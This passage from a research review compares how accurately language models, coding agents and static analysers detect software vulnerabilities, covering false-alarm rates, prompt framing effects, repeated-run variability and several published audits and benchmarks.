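| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 73% | 2.6 |

The better models of 2026 tell the flawed and fixed versions apart more often than GPT-4 did, and they seldom call the fixed version flawed and the flawed one safe. But they still give both versions the same verdict in most pairs. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 64, the two verdicts agreed more often than they would by chance. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that a verdict depends mainly on the text the two versions share. A model seems to judge whether a function looks like the sort of code that has flaws, and adding the missing check rarely changes the verdict.

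Model size made little difference, since the best open model, with 27 billion parameters, did as well as the best of the seven. Tuning models for security work did not help either, since seven models tuned this way had net scores between −3 and +4.

The F1 score, the usual summary measure, does not show any of this. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of the seven on the 1,000 pairs, at 0.67, but a program that answered "vulnerable" every time would get the same score.

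Models' internal activations may distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code better than their written answers do. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of 67 models. When the vulnerable and repaired versions were nearly equal in length, it typically ranked the vulnerable one higher 78% of the time. They scored the written verdicts of six models in the same way and got 50% to 57%. However, the classifier may only have learned that repairs tend to add code, since its score fell to about 55% on pairs where the repair had removed some.

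*Trusting the Tool* found the same pattern in a single family of models. On 187 PrimeVul pairs, a DeepSeek model without reasoning called 36% of all functions vulnerable and caught 45% of the flawed ones. A DeepSeek model with reasoning called 69% vulnerable and caught 78%. These figures imply that the models flagged roughly 27% and 60% of the repaired versions, respectively. The gap between detection and false alarms was about 18 points for both, so the reasoning model flagged more functions but was no better at telling flawed versions from repaired ones.

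*TREAT* (2025) contradicts the other published results, reporting that GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs. The seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran through their developers' interfaces got between 7% and 18% of pairs right, so the 90.8% figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 under four set-ups

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which flaw a model is reporting. ZeroPath, which sells a competing vulnerability scanner, asked for more detail when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 PrimeVul pairs. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) describes four set-ups. In each, the model listed any flaws it saw in a function and was allowed to list none. The set-ups differed in how much justification the model had to give, and in the last it also had to submit its findings to a second agent for criticism. Separate model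 runs matched the findings across the two versions of each function and compared them with the CVE. A security researcher checked 52 of these comparisons and agreed with 98% of them.

The table gives the median of three runs, except in its last two rows.

| Measure | No justification | Limited | Extensive | Extensive, with second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw found, and not reported after the repair | 27.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
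| Vulnerable functions with any finding | 63.4% | 52.2% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| Repaired functions with any finding | 52.4% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Repaired functions with a finding not made before the repair | 27.4% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 24.7% |
| Known flaw found in all three runs | 21.4% | 21.1% | 22.8% | 19.1% |
| Known flaw found in at least one run | 32.4% | 29.2% | 32.6% | 36.8% |

Asking for even a limited justification cut the share of repaired functions with findings from 52% to 37% and lowered detection by only two points. The second agent raised detection slightly but brought back some of the alarms. It also made the results less stable. With it, Opus reported something in the vulnerable version and nothing in the repaired one for 40% of pairs in at least one run, but for only 11% in all three. The totals were nearly the same in each run, although the functions counted in them changed.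 A developer therefore learns rather little from a single clean run of such a tool. Running it again would turn up more real flaws, but presumably more false ones too.

The fourth row is the best evidence that many of the alarms were false. In 16% to 27% of pairs, Opus reported a problem in the repaired function that it had not reported in the older version. Walker considers it implausible that a quarter of fixes introduce a new flaw. ZeroPath has an interest in showing that a model needs a larger system around it, but it has published its code and data. The gap between the rates at which vulnerable and repaired functions were flagged, 11 to 17 points, is also close to what Cichoń and Dmitruk found for Opus 4.8 with a different prompt.

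### Alarms on repaired code that may be right

A function may still have other flaws after one is fixed. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) examined alerts on whole files after a fix and found that, on average, 25% concerned real bugs that were unrelated to the CVE and that developers later fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. The models may have remembered some of those later fixes from their training data. Even so, a tester who counts every alarm on a repaired file as false will overstate the error rate, probably most for the best models.

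Reading the model's explanation avoids this problem. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gives an example from Aisle, another company that sells an AI security system. Six models each examined one function from the FreeBSD operating system three times before its repair and three times after. All 18 runs on the old version found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 on the new version still reported a vulnerability. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time. Most of the others argued that a negative length could pass the new check, but the program stores that length as a type that can't be negative, so these alarms were false. Fort suspects that the prompt encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities. The test also covered only one function, so it is weak evidence about code in general.

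A function read in isolation can also mislead a careful reader. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that requests a larger block of memory and then writes text into it. Developers had corrected the size calculation. GPT-4o, which saw only the repaired function, flagged a risk that the request would fail and the program would write to a null address. That would be a valid concern in many programs, but here a helper function elsewhere stops the program if the request fails. Ding and colleagues had already warned that judging a single function "may be asking an impossible question". Cichoń and Dmitruk note that nobody has measured how well people do on their pairs.

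Li, Xu and colleagues therefore supplied related functions and type definitions with each of 2,000 pairs and used a language model to check the explanations. The 13 models then treated the repaired flaw as still present in only about 10% of cases. In most of those, the model identified the repair but wrongly judged it incomplete. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy. If the 10% applies to it too, it found only about 44% of the flaws. The 10% is not directly comparable with the rates above, because the evaluation concentrated on the known flaw and left out alarms about anything else. The context was also chosen using knowledge of the flaw, which would not be available in an audit. Missing context clearly causes some false alarms on repaired functions, but these results don't establish how many.

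### Harmless code that was never vulnerable

The 15% to 46% range quoted earlier comes from *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, which measures a comparable false positive rate but doesn't describe its harmless functions as repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. The paper's published counts imply 78 vulnerable functions and 72 harmless ones, in C, Java and Python.

| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Difference |
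|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | 41 |

The differences are several times the net scores in the paired tests. The comparison is loose because the data and prompts differ, but it fits the idea that models recognise risky-looking code much more easily than they recognise that someone has made it safe. The models did worst on C, where four of the six caught at least 95% of the flaws but no more than 58% of their alarms were right. There were only 72 harmless functions in all, so each one changes a model's false positive rate by 1.4 percentage points.

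Some testers choose harmless code that looks dangerous. Fort gave more than 25 models a short Java program that appears to put a user's input into a database query but discards the input. Many large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, misidentified which item the program took from a list and called the program vulnerable. Some much smaller models got it right.

Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, apply the idea to whole programs. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 such traps in 26 Python projects deliberately made vulnerable for teaching or competitions. They then ran 15 scanners on the projects.

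| Type of scanner | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysers with fixed rules | 3 | 21% to 61% | 7% to 18% |
| General language models working as agents | 10 | 62% to 93% | 20% to 50% |
| Specialised: Kolega.Dev | 1 | 39% | 81% |
| Specialised: GitHub's SecLab agent | 1 | 61% | 8% |

The general models had higher recall than the static analysers, and all ten had higher precision than the best analyser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 balanced the two best, with 79% precision and 50% recall. Kolega.Dev, Pellew and Raza's own product, ranks first under their preferred score, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. It ranks sixth when the two count equally.

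These precision figures are a poor guide to false alarms elsewhere. Of the 796 labelled places, 676 are vulnerable, so a scanner that reported all 796, including the traps, would have a precision of 85%, higher than 14 of the 15 scanners achieved. Pellew and Raza don't report how often each scanner reported a trap as vulnerable. They also count any finding that matches no label as false, even if it describes a real flaw they missed.

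The projects are also unlike production code, with about one vulnerability for every 30 lines. Sonnet's figures imply roughly 340 real findings and 90 false ones in 20,000 lines. If the code had contained a hundredth as many vulnerabilities and Sonnet had reported the same number of false findings, its precision would have been below 4%. That estimate is probably too low, because code written to be insecure offers more places to raise a false alarm. Because the projects are public and well known, a model may also recognise one and expect it to contain many vulnerabilities.

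### Does the question invite the answer?

Many models in these tests answered "vulnerable" far more often than was justified. In the main test by Cichoń and Dmitruk, GPT-5.2 flagged 88% of all functions, though only half contained the known flaw. But not all models showed this bias. GPT-3.5 and several of the 61 open models called both the flawed and the fixed version not vulnerable in most pairs, and Qwen3-Coder split its answers almost evenly.

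The rate of false alarms also varies with the wording of the request. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code and changed only the text around it. For instance, a prompt might ask the model to confirm that code meets security standards or to identify threats. Verdicts shifted between the reassuring and alarming versions by an average of 33% when the framing of the task changed, 24% when the result of an earlier scan changed and 18% when the description of the code's author changed. Detection and false alarms rose and fell together by nearly the same amount, so precision barely changed. Models that switched to "vulnerable" often could not point to the actual flaw. Telling a model to look for threats therefore seems to make it more likely to raise an alarm but no better at finding flaws.

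A specific claim can affect a model differently from a general warning. In *Trusting the Tool*, the DeepSeek model without reasoning correctly cleared 67% of a set of repaired functions when it received accurate notes about the code. It cleared 79% when the notes falsely said that a safety check was missing. The model seems to have looked for the check because of the false note, and found it.

These tests don't measure the false positive rate of an audit. Someone who shows a model one function and asks about its security usually has a reason, so some bias toward flagging it is sensible. The same model might be less likely to flag a file it came across among thousands. An agent can also open the helper function that GPT-4o wasn't shown, or run the program to check a suspected flaw. None of these tests include the strongest models of late 2026.

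## Two audits of real code with 2025 models

Two tests from 2025 came closer to an auditor's work than tests on single functions do. Semgrep, a company that sells a static analyser, had coding agents search eleven web applications and then checked everything they reported. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, ran OpenAI's o3 model 200 times on part of the Linux kernel. Newer models have long since replaced the models tested, so the scores are out of date.

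### Eleven web applications

The "14% true positive rate" that DZone printed comes from Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). Semgrep ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, on popular, actively maintained open-source Python applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Each agent searched each application once for each of six classes of flaw, for a total of 66 searches per agent. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on a running application.

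| Class of flaw | What an attacker can do | Claude Code: real findings | Codex: real findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure direct object reference | Reach someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the intended folder | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
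| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests to other machines | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Authentication bypass | Get past the login | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| SQL injection | Insert commands into a database query | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| All six | | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

About 20 of the real findings were high severity. The Claude Code searches cost $114, or roughly $2.50 per real finding. Semgrep doesn't report the cost of the reviewers' time, which was presumably far higher.

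Precision also differed greatly between applications. In one, all ten of Claude Code's reports of insecure direct object references were real, and in another, none of seven were. The first application supplied 10 of the 13 real findings in that class. In the other ten applications, 3 of 49 such reports (6%) were real. Different base rates probably explain much of this variation.

The prompt may have added to the false alarms. In it, Semgrep told the agent that someone had already reported "several" flaws of the given class and asked it to find them all. Many of the 66 combinations of application and class probably had no such flaws. Shahriar and colleagues' experiments with wording suggest that this would produce extra alarms, but Semgrep didn't try a neutral version.

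It did try Claude Code's built-in security review command on three of the applications, including the one with ten real access flaws. The command reported far fewer problems, finding one cross-site scripting flaw across all three applications, but it missed all ten access flaws. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic designed the command to review recent changes rather than a whole codebase.

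### What the reviewers counted as real

Semgrep counted a finding as real only if it described an actual vulnerability. The agents often suggested making database queries safer when they were already safe. Semgrep classed these suggestions as false positives, though milder than the rest, but didn't report how many there were. A developer might welcome some of them, but in several cases the agent's proposed fix broke working code in the browser.

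Many reports of insecure direct object references looked correct but turned out to be wrong when the reviewers tested them. Reviewers who only read the code would have given Claude Code a higher precision.

Semgrep's follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), sorts the findings in this class by where the application checks a user's permission. It also adds results for GPT-5-Codex, a newer OpenAI model.

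| Where the application checks permission | Claude Code, Sonnet 4: real findings | Codex, GPT-5-Codex: real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 |
| Across several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatically, in the framework | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 |

(Claude Code's column adds up to 14 real findings, one more than Semgrep's total for the class.) All 37 of Claude Code's reports in the last two rows were false, making up about 80% of its false findings in this class. The agent had the whole repository and could have opened the file containing the check, but its reasoning seldom went beyond one function or file. The newer model did worse, with 2 real findings out of 44.

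More reading would not have prevented every mistake. Some reports correctly described how one user could see another's data, but that data was meant to be public, such as the information on a profile page.

Semgrep has a commercial interest in these results. It has since advertised its own AI product by comparing that product's 61% precision on one customer's code with the 22% from this audit, although the two figures come from different code. Semgrep also withheld the names of the eleven applications while their developers fixed the flaws, so outsiders could not check the verdicts in the original post. Still, the verdicts would have to be badly wrong to change the overall result. If the reviewers had mistakenly rejected 50 of Claude Code's findings, its precision would have been 29%.

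### o3 and one flaw in the Linux kernel

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) wanted to know how often o3 would find a flaw he had already found by hand. The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It was in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol.

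Heelan ran the same request 100 times. Each time, he gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, containing everything relevant to the flaw, and some background on the server. He named the type of flaw to look for and urged o3 to report nothing rather than a false positive. The model had no tools and could not open other files.

| Result in 100 runs | Count |
|---|---|
| Found the known flaw | 8 |
| Reported no bug | 66 |
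| False positives | 28 |

The counts add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands the server handles, and ran the request another 100 times. o3 found the known flaw in one of those runs. While reading the rest of the output, he found a report of a similar flaw he had not known about. That flaw was real and is now listed as CVE-2025-37899.

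Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50 "in this case". He doesn't show the calculation, but two correct reports in 100 runs would give that ratio. If he got it that way, the noise includes runs in which o3 reported nothing, so more than 2% of its reports were correct. The counts are clearer for the smaller amount of code, where o3 made eight correct reports and 28 false ones, a precision of 22%.

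That figure happens to equal Claude Code's precision on insecure direct object references, but the two measure different things. Semgrep tested whole applications, where recall is unknown. Heelan could count how often o3 missed one known flaw, but he had chosen the code because it contained that flaw.

False reports can also hide useful details in the true ones, which neither figure measures. Heelan realised from the report of the new flaw that his proposed fix for the old one was inadequate. When he went back to o3's earlier reports, he found that some had avoided his mistake. He was not sure he would have read them closely enough to notice, given how many of the others were false.

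### Repeated runs find more and report more

Semgrep repeated one of its searches, for insecure direct object references, three times on each of three applications. On one application, the agent reported 3 findings, then 6, then 11, with only partial overlap. On another, each run produced findings that the other two lacked. Semgrep notes that software for tracking vulnerabilities often treats a finding as fixed when it disappears from a scan, but with these agents the same finding may reappear in the next scan as a new one.

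Running a search again is the obvious remedy for missed flaws. If a single run finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

o3 found Heelan's known flaw in 8% of runs, so 28 runs would give a 90% chance of finding it at least once. With the larger amount of code, it found the flaw in 1% of runs, so the same chance would require about 230.

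False alarms also accumulate over repeated runs, because each run can add new ones, while a real flaw counts only once however many runs report it. The table below uses o3's rates from the smaller test, with the pessimistic assumption that no two false alarms are the same.

| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected false findings | Real share of distinct findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.3 | 22% |
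| 10 | 57% | 2.8 | 17% |
| 30 | 92% | 8.4 | 10% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 28 | 3% |

If the false alarms also repeat, precision falls more slowly. The best-controlled experiments on whether they do are from 2026.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude Opus and Sonnet five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. Their employer, Snyk, sells a static analyser, and they used its findings as the reference. The models produced 158 distinct findings that matched the reference, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. Another 161 findings did not match, of which 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared once.

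This contrast is weaker support for keeping only recurring findings than it appears, because Tal and colleagues used a harder test for unmatched findings. They counted a reference finding as matched if the model reported the same type of flaw anywhere in the project, but an unmatched finding had to recur in the same file and on the same line. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a finding is real. In one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in a function that never contacts a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that is probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed.

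Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, tested repetition on a larger scale. Their system used fixed rules to pick out 8,115 suspicious places in an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, and had GPT-5 mini judge each one. Each of ten identical passes produced 125 to 147 findings. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every pass and 55 in only one.

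The model gave the same verdict in all ten passes for 93% of the places. Most places were easy to dismiss, though, so the small share of verdicts that varied between passes was enough to change much of the list of findings.

Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow. A typical pass reported one of them and the ten passes together reported four, while the list of findings nearly doubled. Repetition seems to have helped more here than the table above suggests, but the numbers of known flaws are tiny and nobody checked the other findings. More passes could not have found 16 of the 21, because the earlier stages had not selected them or had filtered them out before they reached the model.

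Semgrep attributes the variation to how agents handle large codebases. A model recalls details less reliably as its context window fills up, and the agent then replaces them with a summary. This may well contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because o3's results varied on a single request of 3,300 lines with nothing to summarise, and the Claude models' results varied on projects of a few hundred lines. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, which is probably enough to change the verdict in a close case.

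### Which weaknesses later models still have

Models from early 2026 still missed flaws more often when they were given more code. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep tested five models on two flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found, running each model eight times per setting. For the flaw in FreeBSD's network file server, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave a partly correct account as their main finding in all 16 runs when they received only the relevant function, but in just 2 of 16 when they received the whole file.

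Conventional tools can do some of this narrowing. In *slice*, a developer who publishes as noperator searched for Heelan's known flaw again, using a static analyser and two GPT-5 models. The analyser proposed 1,722 candidates in 26,400 lines of code. Discarding those whose relevant functions were too far apart left 217. The smaller model cut these to about 9, and the larger model usually kept only the real flaw. The system found the flaw in all 10 runs and produced one extra report, which noperator had not checked. However, noperator had widened the analyser's query until it caught this flaw, so the test shows that the later steps were consistent, but not how well the system would find a flaw that nobody knew about.

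Results on consistency are mixed. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw, running each of five prompts three times. For a given plugin and prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same result in all three runs 95% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 75% and two Qwen models 50%. But some of Gemini's consistency came from repeatedly missing the known flaw, which it found in 48% of runs, compared with 63% for Opus.

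The same pattern is stronger in Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), which covers five scans per model of one application with 27 known access flaws.

| Model | Stability between scans (1 = identical) | Flaws found per scan | Flaws found in five scans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.95 | 14% | 15% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.84 | 16% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.63 | 14% | 22% |
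| Kimi K2.7 | 0.63 | 16% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 reported nearly the same flaws in every scan, so repeated scans added almost nothing. Repeated scans helped the less stable open-weight models more. Even so, all five models together missed 19 of the 27 flaws. Semgrep had picked this application because models did worst on it, and did not measure precision here.

Newer models are not always this stable. Findings varied considerably across *ZeroPath's* three runs of Opus 4.6, and *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports variation even among findings that reviewers had confirmed. Each model ran twice, and the share of its confirmed vulnerabilities that appeared in both runs ranged from 35% to 83%. An average run found between 68% and 91% of the two runs' combined total.

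Precision has changed the most. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gave Claude Code an F1 score of 32% on access flaws. That score doesn't show whether false findings or missed flaws were the main problem. In August, Semgrep (2026) reported precision and recall separately for Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs Mythos. It had 80.1% precision and 13.9% recall on four repositories. Semgrep's own product had 57.5% precision and 59.9% recall on the same code.

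Semgrep supplied both the labels and one of the competitors for that comparison, and the repositories were different from the eleven applications used in 2025. Even so, the difference from Claude Code's earlier 22% is large. On this class of flaw, about one in five of the Mythos findings was false, and the product missed six of every seven flaws that Semgrep knew about.

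## One set of tools on known flaws and on current projects

The audits by Semgrep and Heelan are hard to compare with the benchmarks because the models, tools and types of flaw all differ. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues ran the same tools on code with known flaws and on current open-source projects, which removed some of those differences. On the current projects, more than 90% of the warnings they examined were false (a static analyser's findings are usually called warnings). The exception was OpenAI's Codex agent, which gave few warnings, about 80% of them real.

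The first version of the study, which appeared in January 2026, covered five specialised detectors built around language models and two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. The revised version adds two more static analysers, Clang Static Analyzer and SpotBugs, and two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also runs each specialised detector a second time with GPT-5.4. The number of known flaws rose from 222 to 265, and the warnings examined on current projects from 385 to 6,442. Two of the researchers judged the 385 warnings by hand, but they relied heavily on Codex for the 6,442.

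### How the specialised detectors work

Most of these tools look for a route through a program from a source, where a dangerous value enters, to a sink, where that value can do harm. In a command injection, for example, the source is where the program reads untrusted text, and the sink is a function that runs system commands. The route is harmless if the program makes the text safe before it reaches the sink.

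*LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) introduced IRIS, which divides this work between a language model and CodeQL. The model labels sources and sinks among the functions a Java project uses, CodeQL traces the routes between them, and the model then discards routes it classifies as harmless. A wrong label can add many routes to check, because a few hundred labels sometimes produce thousands of routes. Of 120 known Java flaws, IRIS with GPT-4 found 69 and CodeQL alone found 27.

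*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model follow a value from function to function, reading one function at a time. A separate step rejects paths whose conditions contradict each other. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model read an old fix and write a small program, which then searches for the same mistake elsewhere without further help from the model.

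The other two detectors are LLMDFA, which traces data through code with a series of requests to a language model, and INFERROI, which looks for resources that a program obtains but never releases. Codex and Claude Code choose which files to open and which searches to run, rather than following a fixed procedure as these detectors do.

### Results on the known flaws

The known flaws cover eight types of weakness. In C and C++ these are memory leaks, use-after-free errors and null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing. In Java they are path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting, code injection and resource leaks. A tool counted as finding a flaw if it reported the vulnerable place in the code.

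The January version gives these results:

| Tool | Known flaws tested | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 64 in C and C++ | 27 | 42% |
| KNighter | The same 64 | 0 | 0% |
| CodeQL | The same 64 | 0 | 0% |
| Semgrep | The same 64 | 0 | 0% |
| IRIS | 110 in Java, four types | 38 | 35% |
| CodeQL | 108 in Java, the same four types | 17 | 16% |
| LLMDFA | 44 in Java, two types | 0 | 0% |
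| INFERROI | 50 Java resource leaks | 31 | 62% |
| CodeQL | The same 50 | 5 | 10% |

The static analysers did so badly on C and C++ because their rules cover standard functions for requesting memory, but the Linux kernel has many of its own. CodeQL's rules include `malloc`, for example, but not the kernel's `dev_alloc_skb`, so CodeQL never tracked the memory in one of the leaks. Engineers can add such functions to the rules, but they have to know both the project and the analyser well.

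For the known flaws, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave RepoAudit the exact sources and sinks, which an auditor wouldn't have. It still missed 37 of the 64 flaws. It got the order of execution wrong in 13 of them, and another 11 depended on several parts of a program running at once. For the current projects, the team left RepoAudit on its default settings.

In the revised version, the two general agents had the highest recall on the known flaws, although they still had trouble with complex files. The specialised detectors found some flaws that other tools missed, but having a procedure designed for the task didn't make up for being unable to explore the project freely.

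Precision on the known flaws is much harder to interpret. The January version didn't report it, because most of the surrounding code had no labels. The revised version says that a warning about a real but unlisted flaw may count as a false alarm, as on CyberGym and BountyBench.

On the known flaws, any warning that doesn't match the answer key counts as false. This can make Codex look less precise there than on current projects, where somebody judges each warning on its merits. None of Codex's real findings on current projects was in an answer key, so the same rule would have counted all of them as false and put its precision at zero.

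### Results on current projects

The second test used 24 current projects or parts of projects, nine in C or C++ and 15 in Java. They include five parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. The smallest has about 1,700 lines of code and the largest six million. Li, Jiang and colleagues searched each one for a single type of weakness that had been found in it before. This choice probably made real flaws somewhat more common than in an arbitrary project, which would raise precision.

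Codex's published false-alarm rates were 9.09% in C and C++ and 31.82% in Java, from 44 warnings in total. Claude Code's were 74.07% and 81.82%, from 131 warnings. The first four rows below give the counts implied by these rates and each agent's number of false warnings. The three specialised detectors in the table all ran with GPT-5.4.

| Tool | Language | Warnings judged | Real | False | False discovery rate |
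|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | C and C++ | 22 | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Codex | Java | 22 | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Claude Code | C and C++ | 54 | 14 | 40 | 74% |
| Claude Code | Java | 77 | 14 | 63 | 82% |
| IRIS | Java | 268 | 57 | 211 | 79% |
| INFERROI | Java | 352 | 14 | 338 | 96% |
| LLMDFA | Java | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Codex gave a third as many warnings as Claude Code but more real ones, 35 compared with 28. Claude Code's overall false discovery rate was 79%, not far below the 86% that Semgrep measured in 2025 with an older Claude model. The projects and types of flaw differed, so the two figures don't show how much Claude Code had improved.

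RepoAudit's false discovery rate was above 90%, and KNighter's was between 81% and 96%. Most of the specialised detectors did no better with a recent model than with an old one. INFERROI and LLMDFA were wrong nearly every time even with GPT-5.4, the same model that powered Codex, so a weak model can't explain their errors. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detectors' fixed procedures prevent the model from using its full ability. This seems right, but the detectors also searched for different types of flaw, which may explain some of the gap.

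The average for IRIS obscures how unevenly its real warnings were distributed. All 57 concerned path traversal, and 41 of them were in one project, the learning platform OpenOLAT. All 107 warnings about the other three types of flaw were false.

The Java scheduling library cron-utils appears among both the known flaws and the current projects. The IRIS paper uses an old version to show how the tool finds a code injection flaw that CodeQL alone misses. Using the model's labels, CodeQL proposed eight routes. The model discarded five false ones, and the real flaw was among the remaining three. On a current version of the library, IRIS gave five warnings with GPT-4, all of which the researchers judged false, and none with GPT-5.4.

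### Compared with static analysers

Developers have for years put up with false discovery rates of around 80% or 90% from conventional tools. In the revised study, 1,888 of the judged warnings from the four static analysers were false. The published totals imply that at most 412 were real, so at least 82% of the judged warnings were false. The specialised detectors were therefore not clearly more precise than the static analysers, though several found many more of the known flaws.

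The January version gives separate results for two of the analysers, based on samples of up to ten warnings per project. CodeQL was wrong in 29 of 34 sampled warnings on C and C++ and in 48 of 53 on Java. Semgrep was wrong in 12 of 13 on C and C++ and in all 37 on Java. The five specialised detectors were wrong between 93% and 100% of the time in the same exercise.

An analyser that a company has built for its own code may do somewhat better. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 warnings from Tencent's in-house analyser in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* and found that 328 (76%) were false. Developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each warning.

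A sample of ten can mislead when a tool gives thousands of warnings. CodeQL gave 6,345 on the multimedia project gpac, and six of the ten sampled were false, which suggests a false-alarm rate of 60%. But 4,827 of the warnings were about missing null-pointer checks on the results of functions that never return a null pointer in this project. If all of those warnings were false, as this explanation implies, the true rate was at least 76%.

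### Why the developers' own figures were better

Guo and colleagues reported that 78% of RepoAudit's warnings were correct, at an average cost of $2.54 per project. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that more than 90% of its warnings were false and that it cost an average of $172.77. Both teams used the same model family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran RepoAudit on some of the same parts of the Linux kernel.

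The kernel's sound code explains much of this. Guo and colleagues list it at 1.4 million lines, but their run of RepoAudit made a single request to the model, with about 5,700 tokens of input, and cost three cents. It found one leak that was already known and gave no false warnings. A request of that size can hold a function or two, so RepoAudit must have left nearly all of the sound code unread. When Li, Jiang and colleagues ran RepoAudit on the same part of the kernel in January, it gave 333 warnings, and all ten that they sampled were false.

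Guo and colleagues also ran RepoAudit on nine current projects and reported 185 real bugs at a precision of about 86%. Of those bugs, 86 were null pointer errors in the library libuv and 67 were memory leaks in the caching program memcached. Without those two groups, RepoAudit had 32 real findings and 25 false ones, a precision of 56%. Similar bugs in one project can come from a single habit of its programmers, so recognising that habit can count as dozens of correct findings.

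KNighter's developers, Yang and colleagues, found that about 35% of its reports were false positives. It also found 92 new bugs in the Linux kernel, 16 of which received CVE numbers. They started from 61 old repairs and kept the 37 search programs that passed their checks. Each program had to tell the old flawed code from the repaired code, and a further step revised programs that raised too many false alarms. This selection is a legitimate part of the method, but it favours patterns that work well on the kernel, whereas Li, Jiang and colleagues also used KNighter on other projects and chose the types of flaw themselves.

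Neither comparison shows that the original results were wrong. The developers tested whether a tool could find certain bugs in favourable conditions, while Li, Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing what a new user would experience.

### What caused the false warnings

Li, Jiang and colleagues read 355 reports themselves to draw up a list of causes, then had Codex assign one main cause to each of 5,896 false warnings. The table below groups their results. "Impossible route" combines two of their categories, routes that the program's structure rules out and routes that its conditions rule out.

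| Main cause | Specialised detectors (3,896) | Claude Code (103) | Codex (9) | Static analysers (1,888) | All (5,896) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless point taken for a dangerous one | 76% | 42% | 3 warnings | 38% | 63% |
| Context cut off between functions | 8% | 19% | 0 | 28% | 15% |
| Overlooked safeguard or clean-up | 9% | 18% | 3 | 10% | 9% |
| Impossible route | 6% | 17% | 2 | 22% | 11% |
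| Other | 2% | 3% | 1 | 2% | 2% |

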